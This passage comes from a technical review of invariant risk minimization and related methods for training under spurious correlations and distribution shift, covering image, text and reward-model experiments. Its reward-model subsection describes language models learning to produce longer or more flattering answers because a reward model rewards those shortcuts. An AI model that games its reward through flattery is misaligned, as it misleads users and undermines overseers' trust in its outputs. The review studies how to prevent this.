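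The other three, 1s, 2s and 3s, are the same problems after a rotation that mixes all the features. At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across examples, which breaks their relation to the outcome. The table gives the test error averaged over the three environments, as squared error for the first two rows and as the share of wrong labels for the rest. The ideal predictor is trained with ERM on data whose spurious features are also shuffled.

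| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | AND-mask | Gradient alignment | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Example 1s | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Example 2 | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Example 3s | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

IRMv1 and the AND-mask come close to the ideal only on the regression problems. Gradient alignment does worse than ERM on those problems, as expected from the earlier calculation in which unequal noise made it rely on the effect.

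On Example 2, the errors show that IRMv1 learned to follow the background. In the environment where 30% of the animals are cows, it is wrong 43% of the time, as a predictor that follows the shuffled background would be, and the two error rates match in the other environments as well. Using the animal instead requires very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach, and the penalty nearly vanishes once a predictor fits the training data.

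The failure on Example 3 occurs instead because three environments are too few to rule out every combination of five spurious features. When Aubin and colleagues used about six, IRMv1 and the AND-mask approached the ideal error, in line with the threshold for the Gaussian model. Mixing the features, as in Example 3s, did not hurt IRMv1 but made the AND-mask fail. On Example 2, both methods still failed with more environments, and ERM did better than either.

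Aubin and colleagues also chose hyperparameters by validation in the training environments, where the spurious relation still held. This disadvantages every method that tries to ignore the spurious features, so the table doesn't show the best that each objective can do. But IRMv1 did well on Example 1 under the same rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the failures elsewhere. IRMv1 may have done well there because the search included few settings in which it behaves like ERM.

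### Shifts that occur naturally

The unit tests and Colored MNIST are artificial, and few people need a classifier that learns from photographs and works on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label some cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with changes that occur in actual use, including tissue images from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, satellite images from different years and regions, and product reviews by different users.

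WILDS separates two problems that are both often called "shift". In domain generalization, the test environments are new, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every test environment, but some are rare, and the aim is to do well even on the environment where the model performs worst. For instance, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. Some datasets combine the two problems.

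On all ten datasets, models trained the ordinary way do substantially worse under the shift than on data like their training data. Koh and colleagues report that the existing methods they tried did not close this gap. The earlier results for IRMv1 on tumor images and Fish on wildlife photographs are consistent with that finding.

WILDS cannot show how often ordinary training fails in practice, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where performance drops. They list several realistic changes that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations and the rating of Yelp reviews by different users. Nor does a drop prove that the model relies on a spurious feature. A new hospital may also have blurrier images or patients who are harder to diagnose, and no invariant predictor would remove that part of the gap.

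### Whether the benchmarks can reward invariance

A benchmark can favor an invariant predictor only if relying on the spurious feature lowers accuracy in the test environment. In the simplified Colored MNIST problem, ERM trained on environments with 90% and 80% agreement between color and label learns to predict from color, so its accuracy in a new environment equals the rate of agreement there. The invariant predictor uses the digit instead and is 75% accurate in every environment. If agreement falls from an average of 85% in training to 78% in the test, ERM is still more accurate. The invariant predictor is better only when agreement drops below 75%.

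Most of DomainBed does not test IRM under the conditions it was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. In that case, IRM has no clear advantage over ERM even in theory.

Even in Colored MNIST, only one of the three test environments is a real test. When the test environment has 90% agreement, the training environments have 80% and 10%, or 45% on average. Color is then nearly useless in the pooled data, and ERM learns the digit without any penalty. The same happens when the test environment has 80% agreement. This explains why all three methods score about 72% in the first two columns of the Colored MNIST table when the rule picks a trained model. Of the 31 test environments in DomainBed, only one was built so that a feature that helps in all the training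 environments hurts in the test environment.

A benchmark whose training data already include the reversal makes ERM look robust. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. If color usually agrees with the label in the new environment too, the methods still do far worse in the reversed environment than in the others. If color agrees only 20% of the time in the new environment, the gap mostly disappears. The same happens in the simplified problem. With training environments at 90%, 80% and 20%, color agrees with the label 63% of the time on average, less than the digit's 75%, so ERM predicts from the digit and is right 75% of the time even when color reverses.

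DomainBed's averages are weak evidence against invariance as a principle, but better evidence about its usefulness on the image collections that researchers commonly use, where the relation it keeps a model from relying on may never reverse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that their negative result holds only for the settings they tested, and that every method, including ERM, relies on an assumption about new environments that nobody can test in advance.

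Another possible explanation is that there are too few training environments. DomainBed offers two to five at a time. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* proves a lower bound on the number of environments that any learning algorithm needs for a small error in a new one, and attributes the failure to beat ERM to this shortage. The bound is for the worst case, so it shows that no method can succeed on every problem with so few environments. Particular problems may need far fewer than the bound, as the three-variable example does.

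These experiments are five or six years old and use ResNet-50, a small network by current standards, so the accuracies are out of date, but fair comparison is still a concern. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies the same approach to models that combine several types of input, such as images and sound. It compares nine methods on six datasets with the same networks, data splits, hyperparameter search and selection rule, and adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs. According to its review of earlier benchmarks, DomainBed showed that most reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. The review also describes work on a later dataset, NICO++, that measured how much the inputs and their relation to the label change, and found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

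### Correcting only the last layer

If ERM fails in a new environment, either its features lack the necessary information or its final classifier uses them badly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested which is the main problem on datasets from DomainBed. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments and froze its features. They then trained a new linear classifier on those features, using examples from both the training and test environments, and measured its accuracy on held-out examples from the test environment. They call this cheating because the test environment is supposed to be unseen during training.

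The new classifier was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the environments, though the gap was about 5 points in a few cases. The same procedure did not reliably work on the pretrained network's features before ERM training. So ERM must have learned something useful for the new environment, and the results can't be explained simply by a large network having enough features to fit anything.

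Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the bottleneck is finding a robust linear classifier. The experiment supports the claim about features for these datasets. It doesn't show that anyone could find the right classifier without test data, because examples from the new environment supply the missing information about which features to trust. Better features can also help by themselves, as they did in the earlier rich-feature experiments on tumor images.

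Their own method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), keeps the features frozen and adjusts each environment instead of discarding whatever varies. Let $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ be the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$. With $k$ classes, DARE solves

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\left[\ell\left(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2} x,\, y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{softmax}\left(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2} \mu_e\right) = \frac{1}{k}\mathbf{1} \text{ for all } e$$

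The softmax function turns the classifier's scores into probabilities. Multiplying the features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, called whitening, gives them unit variance and removes their correlations. The constraint requires the classifier to assign equal probability to every class at each environment's average input, so that a shift in the mean does not affect the predictions. The covariance of the test environment is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training adjustments instead.

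Suppose the label has log-odds $2z$, where $z$ is a hidden quantity with variance 1. The network's feature is $x = z$ in one environment and $x = 3z$ in another. The best multiplier for $x$ is 2 in the first and 0.67 in the second, so the feature fails IRM's condition. DARE divides the feature by its standard deviation in each environment, which gives $z$ in both, so a multiplier of 2 works for both. In a new environment where $x = 2z$, the correct adjustment is to multiply by $1/2$. DARE instead uses the average of the training adjustments, 1 and $1/3$, which is $2/3$. It therefore predicts log-odds of $2.67z$, which are overconfident but favor the right label.

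Whitening cannot repair a feature whose relation to the label reverses. In the simplified Colored MNIST problem, if the correlation between color and label goes from 0.8 to −0.8, the correlation after whitening goes from 0.74 to −0.74. DARE's guarantee reflects this limit. The method minimizes the worst-case risk under a model of distribution shift in which new environments can change freely in the directions where the training environments already differ, but only a little in any other direction. Anchor regression makes a similar distinction, and Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss the connection.

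In the reported experiments, DARE does as well as or better than earlier methods that use the same frozen features. Several invariance methods that had trailed ERM in end-to-end training also beat it with these features. This fits the earlier finding that penalties work better on a small final classifier.

Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help further. DARE can use them to estimate the test covariance when they arrive, without retraining. ARM, one of the methods in DomainBed, similarly gives its classifier a summary of the environment's inputs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ARM on Colored MNIST under training validation. When color agreed with the label 90% of the time in the test environment, ARM reached 82.0% accuracy, above the 75% possible from the digit alone. It had trained on environments with 80% and 10% agreement, and the unlabelled images presumably indicated whether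 color usually agreed with the label. When color usually agreed with the label in both training environments but usually disagreed in the test environment, ARM reached only 10.2%, no better than IRM.

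## Text classifiers and reward models

Text has many features that may help a model in training but mislead it in testing, whereas image benchmarks seldom include one. In natural language inference, for example, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, negation words tend to accompany the label "contradiction". Researchers can also insert a shortcut themselves and choose how often it agrees with the label in each environment, which creates the conditions invariance methods were designed for.

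### Three kinds of shortcut

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compare IRMv1 with ERM on three tasks: judging whether Amazon book reviews are helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thriller plots from romance plots. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turns each text into 768 numbers. The researchers keep it frozen and train only a linear classifier on its output. Each task has two training environments and a test environment that reverses the shortcut completely. They create the shortcut in three ways:

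- The label produces it. After flipping 20% of the training labels, they insert a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test.
- A hidden confounder produces it. An unobserved variable changes some of the labels and also determines the inserted word. The word misreports this variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
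- Selection produces it. They insert nothing, but choose texts in which an existing feature fits the label, such as long romance plots and short thriller plots. The feature fits in 70% and 90% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

The table gives accuracy in the reversed test, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
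| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM performs better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it performs worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points because the shortcut still helps there.

The frozen encoder probably contributes to this success. A linear classifier with 768 weights per output cannot memorize 70,000 or more texts, so the penalty doesn't vanish as it does in large networks that fit all their data. Freezing the encoder also ensures that ERM and IRM differ only in their training objective. But most users fine-tune the whole language model, which Grunenwald and colleagues did not test.

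They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the reversed environment, which a real user would not have. In that search, ERM beat every version of IRM when there was a confounder, on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise. This conflicts with the table and with the paper's statement that IRM consistently did better. The search averaged over two strengths of the shortcut, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the confounder results are less reliable than the other two.

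### How far the environments must differ

Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the gap between the two training environments while holding the average strength of the shortcut fixed. With no gap, IRM behaves like ERM because there is no difference between the environments for it to use. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

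Choe, Ham and Park (2020) had earlier found the same pattern on colored digits in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*. On average, color did not match the label in 20% of the training images. Once this rate differed by at least 5 percentage points between the two training environments, IRMv1 did better than chance on a test set where the correlation between color and label was reversed.

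The simplified digit problem with squared error shows why small gaps are difficult. If the rates of disagreement differ by $g$, the correlations between color and label are $0.6 + g$ and $0.6 - g$. The best color predictor on the pooled data multiplies the color by 0.6, and its IRMv1 penalty in each environment is

$$\left(2 \times 0.6 \times g\right)^2 = 1.44\,g^2$$

Its average risk is 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the digit predictor, so IRMv1 ranks the digit predictor higher only if the penalty weight exceeds $0.11 / (1.44\,g^2)$. This threshold is about 8 for a gap of 10 points, 31 for 5 points and 760 for 1 point.

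The useful feature must also be more stable than the shortcut. Choe and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels between environments, so the digit's relation to the label varied too. IRMv1 still reached 70.4% test accuracy when the share differed by 5 points, but accuracy was close to 50% when it differed by 10 points, the same difference as for color. This matters for text because even a good feature, such as the word "excellent", is unlikely to mean exactly the same thing in every source.

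A text version of the experiment replaced color with a full stop or an exclamation mark at the end of a film review. On the reversed test, ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the misleading punctuation (61.5%). That model was very simple, since it averaged word representations and ignored word order.

Label noise makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut, because the rest of the text then predicts the training labels less well. In the book-review task with inserted words, Grunenwald and colleagues found that ERM's accuracy in the reversed test fell from 41.2% with no flipped labels to 6.1% with a quarter of them flipped, while IRM's stayed at 67% to 68%. On news articles with no flipped labels, however, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM scored 73.3% at its default penalty weight. IRM is less useful when the text itself predicts the labels better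 than the shortcut does, as in the earlier image experiments.

### Occupations and actor names

Two further experiments use shortcuts that carry meaning. The first uses Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies in which gender correlates with occupation. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male occupation with a mostly female one and trained classifiers to tell them apart. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the occupation 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test set. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the occupation is otherwise too easy to predict from the biographies.

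Across ten pairs of occupations, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for occupations with similar biographies (43.9 points) than for dissimilar ones (26.9 points), mainly because ERM did worse on the similar pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM improved accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. In a single run with six occupations, ERM alone reached 70.6% on the reversed test, where guessing would give 17%, so a correlation with gender does not always lead a classifier to depend on it.

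The second experiment inserts actors' names into 5% of a set of film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name goes into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. DistilBERT may already associate these names with good or bad films. The table shows the accuracy of ERM and of IRM with a penalty weight of 100.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM |
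|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Actor contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM is much less sensitive to the names than ERM, but it is less accurate on reviews where no name misleads. Among reviews that contain one of the names, IRM is more accurate only if the name misleads in at least 60% of them. If 5% of test reviews contained a name and every name misled, ERM would still be more accurate, at 75.0% to IRM's 71.4%. Tests that include a shortcut in every example and completely reverse it are therefore the most favorable to IRM. A weaker penalty of 10 gave slightly higher accuracy than ERM over the three conditions combined, but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity to misleading names.

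The strong penalty also did not make the classifier ignore the names. Adam Sandler's name in a positive review raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while Morgan Freeman's name in a negative review lowered it by 14.8. The two effects partly cancel, so their average, a loss of 4.9 points, looks close to invariance.

### Fine-tuned models and natural sources

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference after adding an artificial marker to each example. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

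| Model | Marker agrees 80% | Marker agrees 33% | Marker never agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Trained without markers | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

IRM recovers less than half of the accuracy that ERM loses when the marker never agrees with the label. ERM loses much less here than in the experiments with flipped labels. The sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the marker only 80%, so ERM is unlikely to learn to rely on the marker alone.

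To study biases already present in the data, Dranker and colleagues trained a deliberately limited model, such as one given only the second sentence. They sorted examples by whether this model was right, wrong or unsure, then built environments by mixing the three groups in different proportions. IRM did slightly better than ERM on tests that reversed the bias, but its results varied a lot between random seeds. It tended to do better when the bias was strong and affected most examples, and the training set was large. ERM did better when any of these conditions was missing.

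Someone still had to know the bias to split the examples into those environments. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the same study found limited benefits when the environments were the genres of the texts, and IRM showed no consistent advantage on the natural shifts in WILDS either. Two genres can differ in vocabulary and style while negation predicts contradiction equally well in both, which gives IRM no signal to drop negation.

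Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested ERM, IRM and downsampling on data from real sources, including clinical notes from different places and hate-speech collections. They sampled the training data so that positive examples were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed this ratio in the test data. Accuracy in the worst combination of source and label, averaged over three datasets, was 57% for ERM, 59% for IRM and 65% for downsampling, which discards examples until the label is equally common in both sources. Downsampling is simple, but it requires knowing which variable to balance, and it can discard a lot of data when that variable has many rare values.

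IRM may be badly suited to this problem. Suppose 20% of notes are positive in one source and 80% in the other, and a phrase appears in 80% of positive notes and 20% of negative notes in both. A note with the phrase is then positive with probability 50% in the first source and 94% in the second. The phrase is a stable sign of the label, but IRM rejects it because the best prediction from it differs between sources. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this conflict by keeping label proportions equal across environments.

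### Invariant language modeling

The methods so far train classifiers. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) instead applies the idea to language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words. It adapts the game between environments described in the Colored MNIST section. The environments are sources of text, such as an encyclopedia and a news archive, and each has its own output layer in place of a classifier. A batch from one source updates that source's output layer and the shared network below it, but not the other sources' output layers.

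The method keeps the ordinary word-prediction loss. Peyrard and colleagues report that it adds negligible computation and works with any language model. Grunenwald and colleagues summarize its results as clearer in controlled experiments on removing a bias than across broad, mixed collections of text.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery, and the language model will produce longer or more flattering answers.

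Training on preferences without a separate reward model does not reliably avoid such shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of example answers with two preference methods, DPO and KTO, at spurious correlation levels of 10% and 90%. Performance was often but not always worse at 90%. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while imitation did better on tasks with a lot of context.

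Group-invariant learning, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes how the language model is trained, not the reward model. It treats groups of training data as environments. The method finds these groups automatically by looking for the division that makes performance differ most between them, then trains the model to do well on the harder groups. It also limits how far the model can raise its reward on easy data, where shortcuts raise it quickly. But the model may do poorly on a group because the questions are hard, not because it has learned a shortcut. V-REx has the same problem when noise differs between environments.

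*Beyond Reward Hacking: Causal Rewards for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) changes the reward model, aiming for counterfactual invariance, which means that a score should not change if only an irrelevant property of the answer changes. The data rarely contain long and short versions of the same answer, so the method groups answers by length and penalizes differences in how the model represents the groups. For flattery, the groups would be answers that agree with the user and answers that don't.

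There are two ways to make that comparison, and both can go wrong. Suppose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good. A reward model that must approve the same share of both groups will misclassify at least 10% of answers, because length and quality are related. Comparing only answers that received the same human verdict avoids this problem, but it relies on the verdicts being accurate. If people approve every good answer and also half of the bad long ones, then 75% of the approved long answers are good, compared with all of the approved short ones. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would score these two groups differently and be penalized for it. Showing that a penalty has improved a reward model therefore requires checking that the model still distinguishes good answers from bad ones, as well as whether answers have become shorter or less flattering.

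### Truth as agreement between sources

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, extends the invariance principle to judging whether statements are true. He argues that language models learn what is probable in their training text, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Rare events happen, and a falsehood becomes probable if the text repeats it often enough. If one large source kept repeating that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained on it would learn to say so. People would dismiss the claim because encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers contradict it. Lopez-Paz proposes to judge statements by whether different sources agree on them, and cites in support philosophers and physicists who equate objective facts with what stays the same from every point of view.

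He would keep ordinary training for fluency and broad knowledge, and add a test when the model answers a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives could change the answer.
2. Have it answer from each perspective, for instance as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist considering the same symptoms.
3. Ask it what the answers and their reasoning have in common.
4. Give only that common part, or decline to answer if there is none.

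The model could also train on the resulting answers. Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM because written reasoning can reveal shortcuts that a label alone would not, as long as the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The paper reports no experiments, and Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He points out that the perspectives of one model are not independent sources. If three independent experts are each wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If one model gives all three answers and its errors come from its training text, the answers could agree perfectly and still all be wrong 10% of the time. To catch such errors, he suggests using different models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

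## Learning without environment labels

Most of the methods described so far need to know which environment each example came from. But large datasets often combine many sources without recording them, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*. Group-invariant learning, described in the previous section, looks for the groups automatically. Other methods do this too, but each needs an assumption in place of the missing labels, because pooled data alone is not enough to identify which features are invariant.

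### Two ways to split the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, demonstrate this with Colored MNIST. In the pooled training data, color agrees with the label 85% of the time and the digit 75% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, so both agree with it in 63.75% of images, only color in 21.25%, only the digit in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. At least two different pairs of equal-sized environments produce exactly these percentages.

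| Possible split | Color agrees with the label | Digit agrees with the label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | Digit |
| Second | 85% and 85% | 80% and 70% | Color |

IRM can distinguish the two cases if it is given environment labels. Without them, an algorithm receives the same data in both cases and learns the same predictor, which is wrong in at least one.

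Lin and colleagues tested this on a second version of Colored MNIST, built like the second split, in which the digit agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data. The table gives test accuracy on both versions. EIIL, described below, is a method that infers the environments.

| Method | Digit is invariant | Color is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, without environment labels | 67.2% | 17.8% |
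| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

ERM and EIIL each do well on one version and badly on the other. Only IRM, which is given the environment labels, does reasonably well on both.

Lin and colleagues also prove that for any pooled distribution with spurious features, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. The proof uses the fact that one can generate the variables of a joint distribution in any order. In Colored MNIST, for example, one can draw the color first, then the label given the color, and then the digit given both. Color then causes the label, but the distribution of the data is the same.

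The theorem doesn't imply that both processes are equally plausible. Anyone who knows that people labeled the images by reading the digits can rule out the second process, but that knowledge has to come from outside the pooled data.

### Splitting by time or place

Lin and colleagues propose to get this knowledge from an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to divide the data among $K$ environments. It searches for the division on which the current features look least invariant, while the predictor learns features that look invariant even on that division:

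$$\min_{w, \Phi} \max_{\rho} \; R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_k(w \circ \Phi) - \min_{w_k} R_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \right]$$

$R_k$ is the part of the loss that comes from environment $k$. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier for that environment would improve on the shared one.

For example, suppose color agrees with the label 80% of the time in the morning and 90% in the afternoon, while the digit agrees 75% of the time all day. A classifier that uses both features has a loss of 0.511 bits, and training separate morning and afternoon classifiers would lower this by 0.0123 bits. A classifier that uses only the digit has a loss of 0.811 bits, and training separate classifiers would not lower it. The digit alone therefore has a lower objective than either color alone or both features together when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

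ZIN identifies the invariant features $X_v$ if $Z$ meets two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the lowest possible loss when predicting $Y$ from the given variables.

- No division based on $Z$ may help predict the outcome once the invariant features are known: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
- For every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division must reveal that its relation to the outcome changes: $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C$ for some $C > 0$.

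Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient when the method selects among observed features. One of these assumptions excludes problems like the cow example, where the invariant feature determines the label. In such problems, the invariant feature alone already brings the loss to zero, so adding a spurious feature incurs no penalty.

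The first condition rules out any $Z$ that is a direct cause or effect of the outcome, as well as divisions based on the label itself. If $\rho$ could put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative examples in another, the environment would reveal the label, and even the true causes would look unstable.

In a simulation that tested both conditions, the invariant feature was right 80% of the time, and the spurious feature's reliability depended on only one of two map coordinates. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four test environments.

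| Variable used to divide the data | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coordinate along which reliability changes | 77.2% |
| Other coordinate | 16.8% |
| Inputs | 26.0% |
| Inputs and label | 58.9% |

The coordinate that has nothing to do with the change gives about the same result as ERM, which scored 16.6%.

Suitable variables are harder to identify in real data. When Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa, ERM reached 58.3% accuracy. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as the extra variables, but only 62.5% with climate variables. Climate helps predict what grows in a place, so it violates the first condition.

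On a CelebA task where smiling correlates with gender, ZIN had to use other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses, instead of gender labels. With one annotation, it matched ERM's 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. With seven, it reached 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. More variables give ZIN more ways to expose the shortcut, as long as none of them violates the first condition.

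### Using a model's mistakes

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, needs no extra variable. It assumes instead that ordinary training has learned the wrong feature. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde{\Phi}$, usually with ERM on the pooled data, and freeze it.
2. Divide the examples into two environments so that the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
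3. Discard the reference model and train a new one on these environments with IRM or another method that uses environments.

For the second step, let $q_i(e)$ be the probability of assigning example $i$ to environment $e$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to the multiplier $w$ at $w = 1$. EIIL maximizes

$$\sum_{e \in \{1, 2\}} \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_i q_i(e) \, g_i \right|$$

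With the logistic loss, $g_i$ is negative when the reference model classifies the example correctly, because scaling up the output would lower the loss, and positive when it misclassifies the example. ERM usually scales its outputs well, so the gradients sum to about zero over the whole dataset. The objective is then largest when one environment contains all the correctly classified examples and the other contains all the mistakes.

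On Colored MNIST, the ERM reference model relies on color, so it misclassifies the images whose color disagrees with the label. Color agrees with the label in every image of one inferred environment and in none of the other, compared with 80% and 90% of images in the original environments. The digit still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both inferred environments. In the simplified problem with squared error and the color predictor $0.7C$, the objective above is 0.14 for the original environments and 0.71 for the inferred ones.

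EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4 ± 2.7%, slightly higher than the 65.5 ± 2.3% for IRM with the original environments, and a sharper contrast could explain the difference. ERM reached 13.8%. Splitting the images by whether the reference model was right gave 69.0%. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports a smaller difference for IRMv1, 68.0% with inferred environments and 67.5% with the original ones, so inferred and original environments probably work about equally well on this dataset.

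### When the reference model is right

The same procedure is harmful if ERM has already learned the invariant feature. ERM's mistakes are then the images in which the digit disagrees with the label, so the digit looks completely unstable and color looks stable. As a result, IRM discards the digit and keeps the color. In the second version of Colored MNIST, color is the invariant feature and ERM relies mainly on it, so EIIL discards color and its accuracy falls to 17.8%.

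Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the original dataset to control which feature ERM learns. With more than 20% flipped, ERM relied on color, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, the digit was the better predictor, so ERM did well and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with one that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level.

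A user therefore has to know whether ordinary training has gone wrong before using EIIL to correct it. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data with the expected kind of shift. But anyone with such data already knows something about the environments.

The reference model doesn't have to rely entirely on the spurious feature, though. On Waterbirds, where most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, ERM got 97.3% of test images right but only 60.3% in the worst combination of bird and background. EIIL placed most birds with unusual backgrounds in the same environment. Worst-case training on the two inferred environments raised the worst accuracy to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when using the true groups. A reference model trained for a single epoch worked better than one trained for longer. Creager and colleagues suspect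 this is because networks learn easy features like the background first.

Their results on a second real dataset, CivilComments, are less informative. The task is to detect toxic online comments, and the score is the lowest accuracy on any group of comments that mention a particular identity. EIIL raised this score from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the researchers' selection procedure chose a constant classifier as the reference model. A constant classifier is right on every comment with one label and wrong on every comment with the other, so the inferred environments were the toxic and non-toxic comments, and the gain came from balancing these two labels rather than from discovering identity groups.

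Even when inferred environments help, the invariance penalty may not account for most of the benefit. Creager and colleagues altered a census dataset so that the relationship of race and sex to income in the training data was reversed in the test data. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%. Using the inferred environments without the penalty raised it to 69.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%. IRM with random environments reached only 17.6%. Without the penalty, the inferred environments affect training only because each has the same total weight, so each example in the smaller one counts for more.

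### Alternating between clustering and learning

EIIL infers the environments once, so a poor reference model affects everything that follows. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), by Liu and colleagues, instead goes back and forth between finding environments and finding invariant features:

1. Fit $K$ regressions of the outcome on the features currently considered unstable, and assign each example to the regressions according to how well they fit it. At the start, this uses all the features.
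2. Treat the resulting clusters as environments and learn which features predict the outcome in a stable way, with a penalty on differences between the environments' gradients.
3. Use the rejected features for the next round of clustering.

For the first step, HRM fits a mixture model, in which each cluster has a weight $q_j$ and its own regression function $f_j$ with Gaussian noise:

$$\max_{q, f} \sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j \, N\left(y_i;\, f_j(\Psi(x_i)),\, \sigma^2\right)$$

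Here $\Psi(x_i)$ contains the features considered unstable.

Clustering works better after the stable features are removed. Suppose $Y := X_1$ plus noise, while $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise in one hidden source and $-Y$ plus noise in the other, where $X_1$ and the noise terms all have variance 1. Regressing $Y$ on both features gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.5 in the first source and −0.5 in the second. Without $X_1$, these become 0.67 and −0.67, so the two sources are easier to separate. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the stable features are at least as informative when a predictor moves from one source to another as they are within a single source.

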